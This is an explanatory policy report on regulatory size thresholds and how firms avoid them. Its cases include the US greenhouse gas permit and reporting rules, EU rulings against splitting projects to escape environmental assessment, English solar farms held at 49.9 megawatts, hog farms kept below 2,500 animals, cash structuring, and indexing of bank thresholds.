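The weakness of Breyer's reading is that it doesn't set a new threshold. EPA had chosen 100,000 tons, but it had also considered lowering it to 50,000 and planned to keep reviewing it. The majority objected to letting an agency repeatedly decide how many sources to regulate, regardless of the numbers in the statute.

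Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed with the majority that EPA had no right to replace the numbers, but would also have exempted the plants that needed permits anyway. They found it inconsistent to exclude greenhouse gases from the term "pollutant" in one provision and include them in another.

Alito also argued that the permit process itself didn't suit greenhouse gases. Officials are supposed to study a plant's effect on nearby air and weigh, case by case, the costs and benefits of each pollution control. But greenhouse gases have global effects, and nobody can meaningfully calculate how much one plant's reductions would lower the risk of floods or droughts. Changing the threshold would not have solved this problem.

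### Numbers Congress fixed and numbers it left to EPA

The Supreme Court pointed out in a footnote that the Act leaves some other numbers open. The Act defines a plant as "major" at 100 or 250 tons, but it does not specify how much an expansion must add before the plant needs a permit, or how much of a pollutant a major plant must emit before it has to control that pollutant. EPA has set these numbers separately for each pollutant, such as the 40 tons of nitrogen oxides for expansions.

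EPA could therefore set a threshold for greenhouse gases at plants that already needed permits, as long as it justified the number. The Court did not approve 75,000 tons, because EPA had not chosen it as the level below which emissions are too small to matter. EPA may set a threshold for each pollutant because the Act does not specify one, but it may not change the threshold that Congress wrote into the Act.

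The trouble with greenhouse gases came from combining an open-ended list of pollutants with a fixed threshold in tons. EPA could regulate new pollutants as scientists learned more about them, but the threshold stayed the same. A ton of one pollutant can come from a smaller plant, or do more harm, than a ton of another. Congress knew this, since it set a much lower threshold of 10 tons for any single hazardous pollutant. It could also have told EPA to set a suitable threshold for each new pollutant. Because it didn't, EPA had to either apply a number that made no sense for greenhouse gases or leave them out of the test for who needs a permit. Only Congress could give them their own threshold, and it has not done so.

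### Greenhouse gas permits in late 2026

In 2015 the appeals court struck down the parts of EPA's rules that required permits for greenhouse gases alone. According to EPA's *Clean Air Act Permitting for Greenhouse Gases*, the agency proposed changing its rules to match the ruling in 2016, and also proposed a level below which plants would not have to control these gases. The page, last updated in May 2025, lists no final rule. Permit writers have kept using 75,000 tons, which the Supreme Court had declined to approve.

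Even this remaining duty is now in doubt. In February 2026 EPA withdrew the 2009 endangerment finding and repealed the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, effective April 20. Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding* notes that this did not repeal any limits on stationary sources. But the duty to control greenhouse gases applies only if they are "subject to regulation" somewhere in the Act, and the vehicle standards first met that condition. Trinity Consultants' *EPA Recission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding Is Final* warns that the duty may end if the repeal survives in court, unless separate federal standards for stationary sources are enough to preserve it.

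EPA is removing some of those standards too. On September 14, 2026, it repealed most of its 2024 carbon rules for power plants and proposed to repeal the rest (EPA fact sheet, 2026). That proposal had not been finalized by mid-November, and states were divided over it (Hassanein, 2026, *States split over EPA proposal to drop GHG rules for power plants*).

States had already been writing permits without knowing which rules would last. Chemnick (2026), in *Gas plant permits still include EPA's carbon rules*, found that Georgia had put a greenhouse gas limit in the permit for a new gas plant, although the state had sued to stop the 2024 rules. North Dakota's permit for another plant referred to the rules but set no limit, because officials expected EPA to repeal them.

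EPA now also uses the 2014 ruling to argue that it can't regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. According to *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), a critical analysis from Harvard, EPA says the ruling supports defining "air pollutant" separately, and more narrowly, for the section on vehicles. EPA adds that its old reading would cover even water vapor, much as Scalia had argued about steam.

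The comparison is weak because the vehicle section has no threshold in tons. The Court excluded greenhouse gases from the permit test because 100 and 250 tons could not sensibly apply to them. In the same opinion, it described adding greenhouse gases to the existing vehicle standards as a "modest step". The courts had not ruled on the repeal by early November 2026, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests* (Jones, 2026).

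## Can a project be split to avoid environmental assessment?

Air-pollution regulators add up the equipment that a company controls on one site, so the company can't stay under a threshold by counting each machine separately. Roads, peat bogs and solar farms are harder to add up because they can spread over several sites, years and owners, and because the developer usually decides where one project ends and the next begins.

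### Two lists of projects

An environmental impact assessment is a study of how a project is likely to affect people, wildlife, soil, water, air, climate and landscape. In the EU, the developer must supply this information before the authority decides whether to allow the project. The authority can still approve a project if the assessment shows it is likely to cause damage.

An EU directive, first adopted in 1985, sorts projects into two lists. Countries must always assess projects in Annex I, many of which are listed only if they reach a minimum size, such as new four-lane roads of at least 10 kilometers. Annex II covers projects such as shorter roads, peat extraction and new forests. For these, each country can set thresholds, decide case by case (known as screening), or combine the two. Whichever it chooses, the country must assess any project likely to have significant effects because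 of the project's nature, size or location.

Suppose a country requires an assessment for peat extraction on more than 50 hectares, and a company wants to dig up 90 hectares of bog. A single application would require an assessment. If the company files three applications for 30 hectares each, none reaches the threshold, and it digs up the same 90 hectares without an assessment. This is a reporting response. The company could instead make a real response by shrinking the project to 49 hectares, which also avoids the assessment but leaves 41 hectares of bog intact. A rule that adds up the parts of a project catches only splitting.

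### Three rulings against splitting

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) limited the use of thresholds in an early case about Dutch dykes, *Kraaijeveld*. The CJEU (1996) held that countries may use thresholds to help decide which projects need an assessment, but may not exempt a whole class of projects in advance unless those projects, taken together, are unlikely to have significant effects. A court therefore has to consider all the projects a threshold exempts, not just the one in dispute.

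Ireland had thresholds of 50 hectares for peat extraction, 70 for new forests and 100 for land reclamation. The CJEU found in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999) that these thresholds broke the directive, partly because they ignored location. Planting trees on a living blanket bog destroys it, however small the plot. The court suggested setting different thresholds for different kinds of place.

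The thresholds also did not account for the combined effect of many small projects. In the Burren, a limestone landscape full of rare plants and ancient remains, a survey found 59 newly cleared sites totalling 256 hectares. They averaged 4.3 hectares, too small for a threshold of 100 hectares to cover. Ireland replied that this was a tiny part of the Burren, which covers about 30,000 hectares. But 31 of the sites were in areas proposed for protection.

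Nothing suggests that the people clearing these sites were splitting a larger scheme. Ireland argued that the European Commission had to prove that developers had actually abused the thresholds. The court disagreed. The directive is meant to prevent damage, and the wording of the Irish rules was enough to show that they allowed it. The ruling therefore covers both deliberate splitting and unrelated small projects whose effects add up.

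The city of Madrid divided the rebuilding of its M-30 ring road into 15 sub-projects, only one of which exceeded the regional threshold of 5 kilometers. Some estimates suggested that the whole scheme would increase traffic by nearly 25 percent. The city denied that it had meant to avoid the directive. In *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), the CJEU held that splitting a project can't defeat the directive's purpose, whatever the developer intended. The court later applied the same principle to power lines that cross a border. A country must assess a high-voltage line longer than 15 kilometers even if less than that is on its own territory.

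### When do several parts form one project?

Madrid's sub-projects were easy to connect because the city had named the whole scheme "Madrid calle 30". The Court of Justice left the final decision to the Spanish judge, who was to consider how close together and how similar the works were, and how they affected one another.

English courts ask similar questions. In *Wingfield v Canterbury City Council* (2019), the High Court considered whether the parts had the same owner, whether the authority decided on them at the same time, whether one could function without the other, and whether the developer would have built each part without the other. By these tests, three 30-hectare peat plots with one owner and a shared drainage system are a single project. If the plots instead have unrelated owners who would each dig whatever the others did, they are separate projects, but the authority may still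 have to consider their combined effect when it screens them.

Ownership is the easiest of these tests to check and probably the easiest to evade. Sierra Club (2024), in campaign material on industrial livestock farms, describes a hog business spread over three parcels, one of which belonged to a trust in the name of the owner's father. A test of whether the barns work as one business would be harder to evade, but an official would have to find out who feeds the hogs and where the manure goes.

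### Segmentation in the United States

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 has no general size threshold. Federal agencies must prepare a full assessment for major actions that significantly affect the environment. Splitting a project, which American lawyers call segmentation, therefore works by making each part look insignificant. Federal rules from 1978 required agencies to study "connected" actions together, for example when one could not go ahead without the other. Courts often asked whether a part had "independent utility", meaning that it would be worth building even if the rest never was, as with a stretch of highway that connects two towns.

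In 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed what agencies have to consider beyond the project itself. A federal agency had approved an 88-mile railway in the Uinta Basin, an oil-producing region of Utah. According to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), environmental groups and a Colorado county argued that the agency had not examined the consequences closely enough, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. It held that NEPA did not require the agency to consider upstream and downstream projects "separate in time or place" from the railway, as SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) reports. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) adds that agencies can leave out the effects of projects they don't control.

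The ruling doesn't permit an agency to approve the railway as eight 11-mile pieces and call each one insignificant, because those would be parts of one project. But the court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies, which makes it harder to challenge an agency's decision about where a project ends. The White House office that wrote the 1978 rules withdrew them in 2025 and left each agency to follow its own procedures. An American agency can now often ignore the kind of combined effect that Ireland had to consider.

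### British solar farms at 49.9 megawatts

The clearest cluster of projects below a planning threshold is in England. Under the Planning Act 2008, a solar farm with a capacity above 50 megawatts needed consent from a government minister, while the local council decided on smaller ones. The threshold determined who gave permission, not whether the project needed an environmental assessment, but the national process was much slower. Frankham X Alpaca Communications' *6 months on* (2026), a paper by two consultancies, compares typical times:

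| Route | Time to consent |
|---|---|
| Local council, approved at first attempt | 12–18 months |
| Local council, refused and then approved on appeal | 18–30 months |
| National consent | 3–4.5 years |

National consent for a farm just above 50 megawatts typically cost between £750,000 and £2 million. The council's fee for the same farm would be about £183,000. The saving is smaller than the difference between these figures, because a developer who applies to the council also has to pay for surveys and advice.

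*Solar industry welcomes English planning reforms* (2024), a statement by the trade body Solar Energy UK, counted 174 solar farms in England built or planned at 49.9 megawatts, and none between 50 and 99.9. Lloyd and Green, analysts at the property firm Savills, looked at 1,844 projects from 2010 to 2024 that had won permission or were awaiting a decision. Only 12 exceeded 50 megawatts, and the smallest of those was 138 megawatts. Developers who had to go through the national process evidently chose projects large enough to justify it.

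Neither count comes with an estimate of how many farms of each size there would have been without the threshold, so neither measures excess mass. But developers can add solar panels in small steps, so it is hard to think of a technical reason for 174 farms at 49.9 megawatts and none at 60. Lloyd and Green could not make a similar comparison for wind, because a de facto ban on new onshore wind farms in England hid any effect of the threshold.

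Much of this seems to come from developers building smaller farms rather than splitting large ones. According to Frankham X Alpaca Communications, a developer offered a 75-megawatt grid connection would often build 50 megawatts and leave the rest unused. The counts don't show how many of the 174 farms are next to another farm with the same owner.

In a Lords debate recorded in Hansard (2025), the energy minister, Lord Hunt, said developers were artificially capping their projects and wasting land and grid connections. Solar panels had become more efficient since 2008, so a medium-sized site could now exceed 50 megawatts. The government first proposed a threshold of 150 megawatts, then settled on 100, which took effect on December 31, 2025.

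Frankham X Alpaca Communications list seven early projects that use the new rules. Two have capacities of 55 and 60 megawatts, sizes that developers had previously avoided, and the other five are between 98 and 100 megawatts. The cluster seems to be moving to the new threshold, but seven examples can't establish this, and developers had originally planned two of the five larger projects for the national process. The government plans to monitor the clustering.

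Screening decisions also don't always follow a project's size. In March 2026 the council in Melton, in the English Midlands, decided that one of the seven, a 99.9-megawatt farm, didn't need an environmental assessment.

### Hog farms below 2,500 head

Economists have measured avoidance more carefully among American hog farms. In 2003 the EPA tightened its manure rules for large livestock farms, defined for hogs as those with at least 2,500 animals. Sneeringer and Key (2012), in *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size*, compared the 2002 and 2007 farm censuses. In 2002 the number of farms changed smoothly with size around 2,500 hogs, but by 2007 it dropped sharply at that size. They estimated that 8 percent of the farms near the threshold that would otherwise have come under the rules had stayed just below it, and up to 23 percent in some states.

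*Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011), the full study, found that the avoidance came mainly from new farms that started just below the threshold, rather than from farms that had shrunk. Chicago Policy Review's *Going Half Hog* puts the avoidance rate among new farms at 10.5 percent. This makes sense because a farmer who has already built barns for 3,000 hogs loses money by leaving them partly empty, while a new farmer can build smaller barns. But a farm census may not show that two farms belong to the same family, so some of the new farms could be parts of a farm that was split.

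Avoidance matters less if farms below the size threshold pollute little. *Size-based regulation and water quality* (Chen, Lade and colleagues, 2025) tested this by linking records of hog farms in Iowa to water monitors downstream. After the 2003 rules, ammonia fell by 6 to 8 percentage points downstream of large farms, but pollution rose downstream of medium-sized farms, which were exempt. Medium-sized farms had also become more numerous relative to large ones, and the study estimated that the rules made little difference to water quality overall. This doesn't show that farms stayed medium-sized because of the rules, but the exempt farms clearly did some harm.

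A field study in Wisconsin supports the same conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection* (2025) used a computer model and on-site checks to find farms that spread manure in winter, when it easily washes into rivers. A considerable share of the cases came from farms below the state's threshold of 1,000 "animal units", a common scale for different kinds of livestock. The study recommends rules that become stricter gradually with size. Farms would then have less reason to stay at 999 units, and the rules would also cover farms that really are smaller, which a rule against splitting would not.

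### Adding up, looking back and looking below

An aggregation rule counts related projects together. This works well when the projects have one owner, but can be unfair when they have different owners. Suppose two landowners each want to dig up 30 hectares of the same bog, and the threshold is 50. The first to apply needs no assessment, while the second brings the total to 60 and has to pay for one, even though both do the same damage. Landowners would have a reason to rush their applications.

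A look-back period is meant to stop developers from spreading the parts of a project over time. Ireland's 70-hectare rule for forests already had one, which counted any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. A company could still plant 210 hectares in a little over six years by planting 70 at a time and waiting out the three years in between. Three companies could plant 210 hectares between them at once, which was one of the court's objections. A ten-year period would make waiting less attractive, but a farmer who planted 60 hectares eight years ago would then need an assessment to add 15.

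Authorities can also screen projects below the threshold. Countries may combine thresholds with case-by-case examination, according to guidance from Ireland's Department of Housing, and Irish planners now carry out at least a brief preliminary examination of smaller projects. This can catch split projects, projects sized just below the threshold, and small projects in fragile places. But it takes officials' time. If each check took three hours, 2,000 small projects a year would keep nearly four people busy full-time. Developers also lose the certainty that a small project is exempt.

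### Making splitting a crime

US law goes further with cash. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Someone with $27,000 could avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000 in different weeks. Since 1986, splitting transactions to avoid the report has been a federal crime known as structuring, even if the person earned the money legally.

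The offense depends on purpose, so it needs no look-back period and no test of which deposits belong together, but purpose is hard to prove. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler used $100,000 in cash to buy cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each from several banks. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not shown that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that a defendant meant to avoid the report.

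The law can also hurt people who have done nothing else wrong. A shopkeeper whose insurance covers only $10,000 in cash has a good reason to deposit $9,000 at a time, but this looks just like structuring. After complaints that the tax authorities had seized lawfully earned money from small businesses, Congress in 2019 restricted such seizures to money that came from a crime or that someone had structured to hide one. An offense of splitting construction projects would have the same problem, because developers often build in phases so that the income from one phase can pay for the next.

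## What can a threshold achieve when it triggers only reporting?

Hog farmers stop just short of 2,500 animals, and solar developers stopped just short of 50 megawatts, to avoid the expense of crossing those thresholds. A threshold that only requires firms to measure and report should give them much less reason to stay below it. For example, EPA's *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2009), the rule that set up the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, requires sources above certain thresholds to monitor and report their emissions but not to reduce them.

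### Why 25,000 tons?

In a spending law in late 2007, Congress told EPA to require reports above "appropriate thresholds" in all sectors of the economy but did not specify the numbers, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2009) explained. EPA could therefore choose a number that made sense for greenhouse gases, which the law on permits did not allow. For most facilities, it chose 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

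EPA's reporting threshold of 25,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year is roughly what comes from burning 131 rail cars of coal, or from the yearly energy use of 2,200 homes, according to *Nation to Begin Disclosing Major Sources of Global Warming Pollution*. EPA also considered thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tons. By the same conversion, these equal about 88, 880 and 8,800 homes, so the lowest would have reached many large apartment buildings.

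EPA estimated that the 25,000-ton threshold would bring in about 10,000 facilities and cover 85 percent of US greenhouse gas emissions, according to another law firm, Bergeson & Campbell. A lower threshold could have added at most 15 percentage points, and in practice less, because the only farm emissions in the program came from manure at large livestock operations. The number of reporters could have grown by a much larger proportion. The 100-ton permit threshold, which counts potential emissions, would have covered about 600 times as many sources.

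A small number of companies can report a large share of national emissions because fuel suppliers report too. A refinery reports the carbon dioxide that its gasoline will release when drivers burn it, so EPA doesn't need a report from each driver. But a gas supplier and a power station that burns its gas can both report the same carbon, so adding up every report would overstate national emissions.

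Facilities in some industries must report whatever their size. EPA's *GHG ICR appendix A 9-18-09* (2009), which lists thresholds by industry, marks these industries "All In". One is the production of adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon. Making it releases nitrous oxide. The United States has only a handful of adipic acid plants, so exempting the smaller ones would save almost nothing. In all, about 8,200 facilities, suppliers and carbon dioxide injection sites now report each year, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

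The program counts a facility's actual emissions, not its potential to emit, so a plant may have to calculate its emissions to find out whether it must report them. EPA spares the smallest plants this calculation. A plant that would report only because of the fuel it burns is exempt if its equipment has a combined capacity below 30 million Btu an hour. Even if such a plant burned coal nonstop, it would emit only about 24,500 tons a year.

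### A cheap duty with a slow exit

In 2009 EPA expected the program to cost businesses $115 million in its first year and $72 million a year after that. With 10,000 reporters, the later figure is about $7,200 per reporter. A plant that emits 25,000 tons a year from burning natural gas spends around $1.9 million a year on fuel if gas costs $4 per million Btu, so few owners would give up much production to avoid reporting. But a plant at 25,100 tons could avoid it by cutting output by less than half a percent.

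The program's exit rule removes most of that incentive. A facility must start reporting after one year at or above 25,000 tons. It may stop only after five consecutive years below 25,000 tons, after three consecutive years below 15,000, or when it shuts down the operations that emit. A plant that slips from 25,100 tons to 24,900 must file five more reports before it saves anything, and one year back at 25,100 restarts the count. A plant that cuts its emissions to 14,000 tons can stop after three years. France's PACTE law instead delays entry.

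Requiring facilities to keep reporting for a time after they fall below the threshold also makes the data more useful. If they could stop immediately, a plant that cut its emissions from 30,000 tons to 20,000 would drop out of the records, and the public would not see the cut.

The rule doesn't stop the owner of a plant that has never reported from staying at 24,000 tons indefinitely. It gives the owner slightly more reason to do so, because one busy year could require six reports instead of one. At $7,200 each, six reports would cost about $43,000.

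### Does publishing emissions reduce them?

Three studies estimate that mandatory disclosure reduced emissions by 7 to 8 percent, though they did not all measure the same thing.

*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that American manufacturing plants in the program cut their emissions by 7.9 percent after the data became public. EPA published the first reports, which covered 2010, in January 2012. The study attributes the cut mainly to benchmarking, because managers could now compare their plant's emissions with those of similar plants. Concern about future climate laws seems to have motivated them to make the comparison.

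It is hard to know what these plants would have emitted without the program. Most had published nothing before it began, and plants below the threshold still don't report. Natural gas also became unusually cheap in 2012, which gave coal-burning plants a separate reason to switch to a cleaner fuel.

Power plants are easier to study because researchers can estimate their emissions from data the plants give the government, even for plants outside the program. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (2021), Yang, Muller and Liang compared plants that had to report with plants that didn't, before and after the program began. The reporting plants reduced their emission rate, the carbon dioxide released per unit of electricity, by 7 percent relative to the others. The effect was stronger at plants owned by publicly traded companies, which suggests that pressure from investors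 mattered. Total emissions can still rise when the rate falls, because a plant that cuts its rate by 7 percent but generates 10 percent more electricity emits about 2 percent more carbon dioxide.

The same study found signs that companies with both reporting and exempt plants had shifted emissions to the exempt ones. Suppose a company has a reporting plant that emits 100,000 tons and an exempt one that emits 20,000. If it shifts generation that emits 4,000 tons to the exempt plant, its published emissions fall by 4 percent, but its total emissions stay the same. A researcher comparing the two plants would see an even larger apparent effect, because emissions fell by 4 percent at one and rose by 20 percent at the other. Yang and colleagues compared rates rather than tons, but shifting can inflate their estimate in a similar way. The threshold limits the shifting because an exempt plant that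 reaches 25,000 tons must also report.

The third study, *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021), examined a 2013 British rule requiring publicly listed companies to publish their emissions in their annual reports. It compared these companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Both groups had plants in the EU's carbon market, which had required verified emissions figures for years, so the researchers had reliable data from before the rule. The British companies cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

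Britain also introduced an additional carbon tax on fuel for power stations in 2013, so a fall in emissions at power stations alone would prove little about the effect of disclosure. The disclosure duty applied only to listed companies, so a company could lower its published figure by selling a dirty plant to a private owner who would keep running it.

Similar results from different settings make it fairly likely that disclosure has some effect. It is less clear that disclosure would have the same effect if firms expected no further regulation. In 2009 Congress was debating a cap-and-trade system, under which large emitters would have needed a permit for every ton. Kelley Drye's *EPA Finalizes Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule* noted that the reporting program covered roughly the same sources and would make cap-and-trade quicker to introduce. Congress never passed it, but a manager who cut emissions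 in 2012 may have been preparing for a carbon price as much as responding to publicity.

### From a report to a bill

EPA used the reports to compile the national inventory of greenhouse gas emissions, according to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*. It also wanted them for writing rules, and in *Revisions and Confidentiality Determinations for Data Elements Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2024) it added several industries and asked for more data to inform "a wide variety of Clean Air Act provisions". Outside groups use the data to identify large polluters, as the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative did in *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026).

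Congress went further in 2022 and told EPA to charge oil and gas facilities for methane they had reported. The charge was to apply only to facilities reporting more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, and only to their methane above a set allowance. It began at $900 a ton for 2024 emissions, so a facility 500 tons over its allowance would have owed $450,000. EPA had chosen the 25,000-ton threshold for a reporting duty that cost little, and using it for the charge gave some firms a real reason to stay below it.

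In its 2024 revisions, EPA raised the weight it gives a ton of methane from 25 to 28 tons of carbon dioxide, so a facility that emits only methane now reaches 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent with 893 tons of methane instead of 1,000.

The charge has not taken effect. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) reports that in March 2025 Congress struck down the agency's rule for collecting it, and that in July Congress delayed the charge so that it first applies to emissions from 2034.

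Oil and gas companies still worry about what they have to publish. Another 2024 rule tightened the methods for calculating their methane emissions. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026), an investigation for the climate news site DeSmog, quotes an analyst who told a private industry meeting that the rule would be a "major PR headache". One consultant predicted that some companies' reported methane would rise four- to tenfold, while another expected an increase of about 16 percent. Such increases would come from better counting rather than new leaks, so the older figures may have been far too low. The predictions also show how much reported emissions can depend on the method, which matters for any study that uses them to judge whether disclosure works.

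### The plan to end the program

On September 16, 2025, EPA proposed to stop collecting reports from 46 of the program's 47 categories, starting with data for 2025. It treated oil and gas separately because Congress had required reporting from that industry in the 2022 law. Gas distributors would stop reporting permanently, and the rest of the industry would be excused until 2034.

EPA argues that the program has "no material impact" on the agency's core mission of improving health and the environment, and estimates the savings for businesses at up to $2.4 billion. That is nearly $300,000 per current reporter over the whole period, far more than the 2009 estimate implied. The stricter methane methods probably account for much of the difference.

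EPA's argument has some merit, because the program was never meant to cut emissions directly. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the studies of disclosure, or with EPA's statement a year earlier that the data would inform many other rules. It is also partly self-fulfilling, because EPA has less use for climate data when it is repealing its climate rules.

Many of the businesses that would save money without the program asked EPA to keep at least part of it. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, these businesses said the program helped them meet foreign legal requirements and show customers that American products had low emissions. Santarsiero found that oil and gas companies took this position in public while privately pressing EPA to weaken the methane rules. The two positions are compatible, because a company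 can value an official figure to show investors and still prefer the method that makes the figure smaller.

EPA has not yet decided, but it has repeatedly put off the next reports. In February 2026 it moved the deadline for 2025 data from March 31 to October 30, as the National Association of Manufacturers had requested (NAM's *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future*). Environmental groups sued in April, arguing that the delay was unlawful and denied the public "vital information" (Bloomberg Government's *Green Groups Sue EPA Over Latest Greenhouse Gas Reporting Delay*, 2026). On October 8 the agency postponed the deadline again, to March 10, 2027. It said that it needed more time to consider comments on the proposal, and that companies should be able to benefit from any changes it makes for the 2025 reports (EPA, 2026).

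The public will therefore get the 2025 figures almost a year late, if at all. The delay weakens benchmarking even without a repeal, because a plant manager can't compare this year's performance with figures that competitors haven't filed. Some states are building their own systems. Sidley Austin's *New York is Latest State to Finalize Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rules* describes New York's mandatory program. If EPA ends the federal program, a company with plants in several states may have to track several thresholds instead of one.

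## Should a threshold rise with prices, growth or population?

Unlike a threshold in tons of carbon dioxide, a threshold in dollars falls in real terms as prices rise. If a law never adjusts it, inflation and economic growth push more and more firms over it. A bank with $8 billion in assets in 2010 was below the $10 billion threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act. If its assets then grew only as fast as consumer prices, it had about $11.8 billion by 2025 and had to meet the extra requirements, although it was no larger in real terms.

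*Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision*, a 2018 note by Federal Reserve economists Hou and Warusawitharana, found signs of this drift. The number of US banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets rose substantially between 2009 and 2017, and their combined assets grew faster than the economy. The number of larger banks did not rise, perhaps because banks avoided crossing the next threshold or because regulators examined big mergers more closely.

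The note also suggests that drift adds to the clustering that Morgan and Yang found below $10 billion. The average number of banks with between $8 billion and $10 billion rose from 10.5 in 2003–2006 to 22.6 in 2015–2017, while the number between $10 billion and $12 billion stayed at eight or nine. As the economy grew, more banks came close to the threshold, and many seem to have stopped growing just below it.

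### Three answers for a $10 billion threshold

Indexation can prevent this drift, but the result depends heavily on which index is used. The growth rates for mid-2015 to mid-2025 come from Bank Policy Institute (2025), a comment letter from a group that represents large banks. The figures for the five years before mid-2015 are approximate and come from official statistics. Nominal GDP is the value of a country's output at current prices.

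| Index | Growth 2010–2015 | Growth 2015–2025 | $10 billion from 2010 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 9% | 35% | $14.7 billion |
| Total banking assets | 19% | 61% | $19.2 billion |
| Nominal GDP | 22% | 66% | $20.3 billion |

A bank with $17 billion in assets would be above the threshold under the price index and below it under the other two.

Nominal GDP grows faster than prices because it also reflects rising output. From 2015 to 2025, output grew by 26 percent and prices across the whole economy by 32 percent, so nominal GDP grew by 66 percent (1.26 × 1.32 = 1.66). The gap widens with time. Over the past three decades, consumer prices rose by 111 percent and nominal GDP by 299 percent, so a $10 billion threshold from the mid-1990s would now be about $21 billion if indexed to consumer prices and $40 billion if indexed to nominal GDP.

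### The FDIC's rule of November 2025

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) ties some of its thresholds to consumer prices. Its rule *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, in force since January 1, 2026, raised several old thresholds and set a formula for future increases.

| Threshold | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Bank assets at which an independent yearly audit is compulsory | $500 million | $1 billion |
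| Bank assets at which managers and auditors must also assess controls over financial reporting | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Loans to insiders that certain banks must disclose (or 10 percent of capital, if less) | $5 million | $10 million |
| Loss to a failed bank that bars those responsible from buying its assets | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The audit duty no longer applies to 778 banks, and the duty to assess controls no longer applies to 727. Some will still have audits because state law or investors require them. About half of the banks that were already exempt had an audit.

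Inflation explains the increase in the audit threshold, which had been $500 million since 1993, but not the increase in another threshold from $1 billion to $5 billion. That second threshold dated only from 2005, and even three decades of inflation would have raised it to only $2.1 billion. The FDIC justified the $5 billion figure on the grounds that it covers about 7 percent of banks, as the thresholds did in 1993 and 2005.

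For the audit threshold, the FDIC pointed instead to the number of banks covered, which is about 1,000, as it was in 1993. But the total number of insured banks has fallen since then from around 14,000 to about 4,500, so the share covered has risen from 7 percent to 23 percent. A regulator that can choose whether to hold constant the threshold's real value, the number of banks covered or the share covered can defend very different thresholds as a return to the original scope.

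The formula for later increases leaves less room for such choices. Every two years, starting on October 1, 2027, the FDIC will raise most of these thresholds in line with CPI-W, an index of the prices that urban wage earners and clerical workers pay. If prices rise by more than 8 percent before then, it will make the increase a year early. It will not lower thresholds when prices fall, but it will not raise them again until prices have recovered.

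Suppose prices rise by 6 percent in the first two years, fall by 2 percent in the next two and then rise by 4 percent. The $5 billion threshold rises to $5.3 billion, stays there even though the formula gives $5.2 billion, and then rises to $5.4 billion.

### Which index suits which rule?

The FDIC rejected indexing thresholds to nominal GDP partly because GDP swings with the business cycle and is often revised. The Bank Policy Institute replied that revisions should cancel out over time and that long-run growth matters more than a recession. The FDIC's practical objections seem minor for a threshold that changes every few years. Its better argument was that many of its rules target banks of a certain size rather than a certain share of the economy, and banks are larger if the whole industry grows in real terms.

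Bradford's formula supports the FDIC's position on audits, because it raises the cutoff for an exemption with the fixed cost of complying. If inflation doubles the price of an audit and nothing else changes, the cutoff doubles too. Economic growth does not raise the price of an audit in the same way, so it gives no reason to exempt larger banks.

The argument is different for rules meant to protect the financial system, because a bank with $700 billion in assets matters less in an economy of $30 trillion than in one of $20 trillion. The Bank Policy Institute therefore wants regulators to use nominal GDP for these thresholds and to consider price indices for others. It calculates that the $700 billion threshold for large banks would have reached $969 billion by mid-2025 if it had risen with GDP since the end of 2019.

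Another trade group, the American Bankers Association, has argued for indexing thresholds to the total size of the banking sector. Mondres and Carney (2025), in *ABA Viewpoint*, proposed adjusting them every three years, because annual changes make it hard for banks to plan. The FDIC had a good reason to reject this kind of index. A few very large banks hold much of the industry's assets, so their growth could raise a threshold for small banks that had not grown.

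### What the Federal Reserve plans for larger banks

The Fed's Michelle Bowman called nominal GDP a "simple solution" in January 2026, according to Banking Dive. *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* estimated that five banks would drop out of Category III, the tier that normally begins at $250 billion.

In March the Fed proposed indexing parts of its capital rules. The factors in the surcharge for the most important global banks would follow a three-year average of nominal GDP, while various other capital thresholds would follow CPI-W (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Bank Policy Institute had recommended a similar division.

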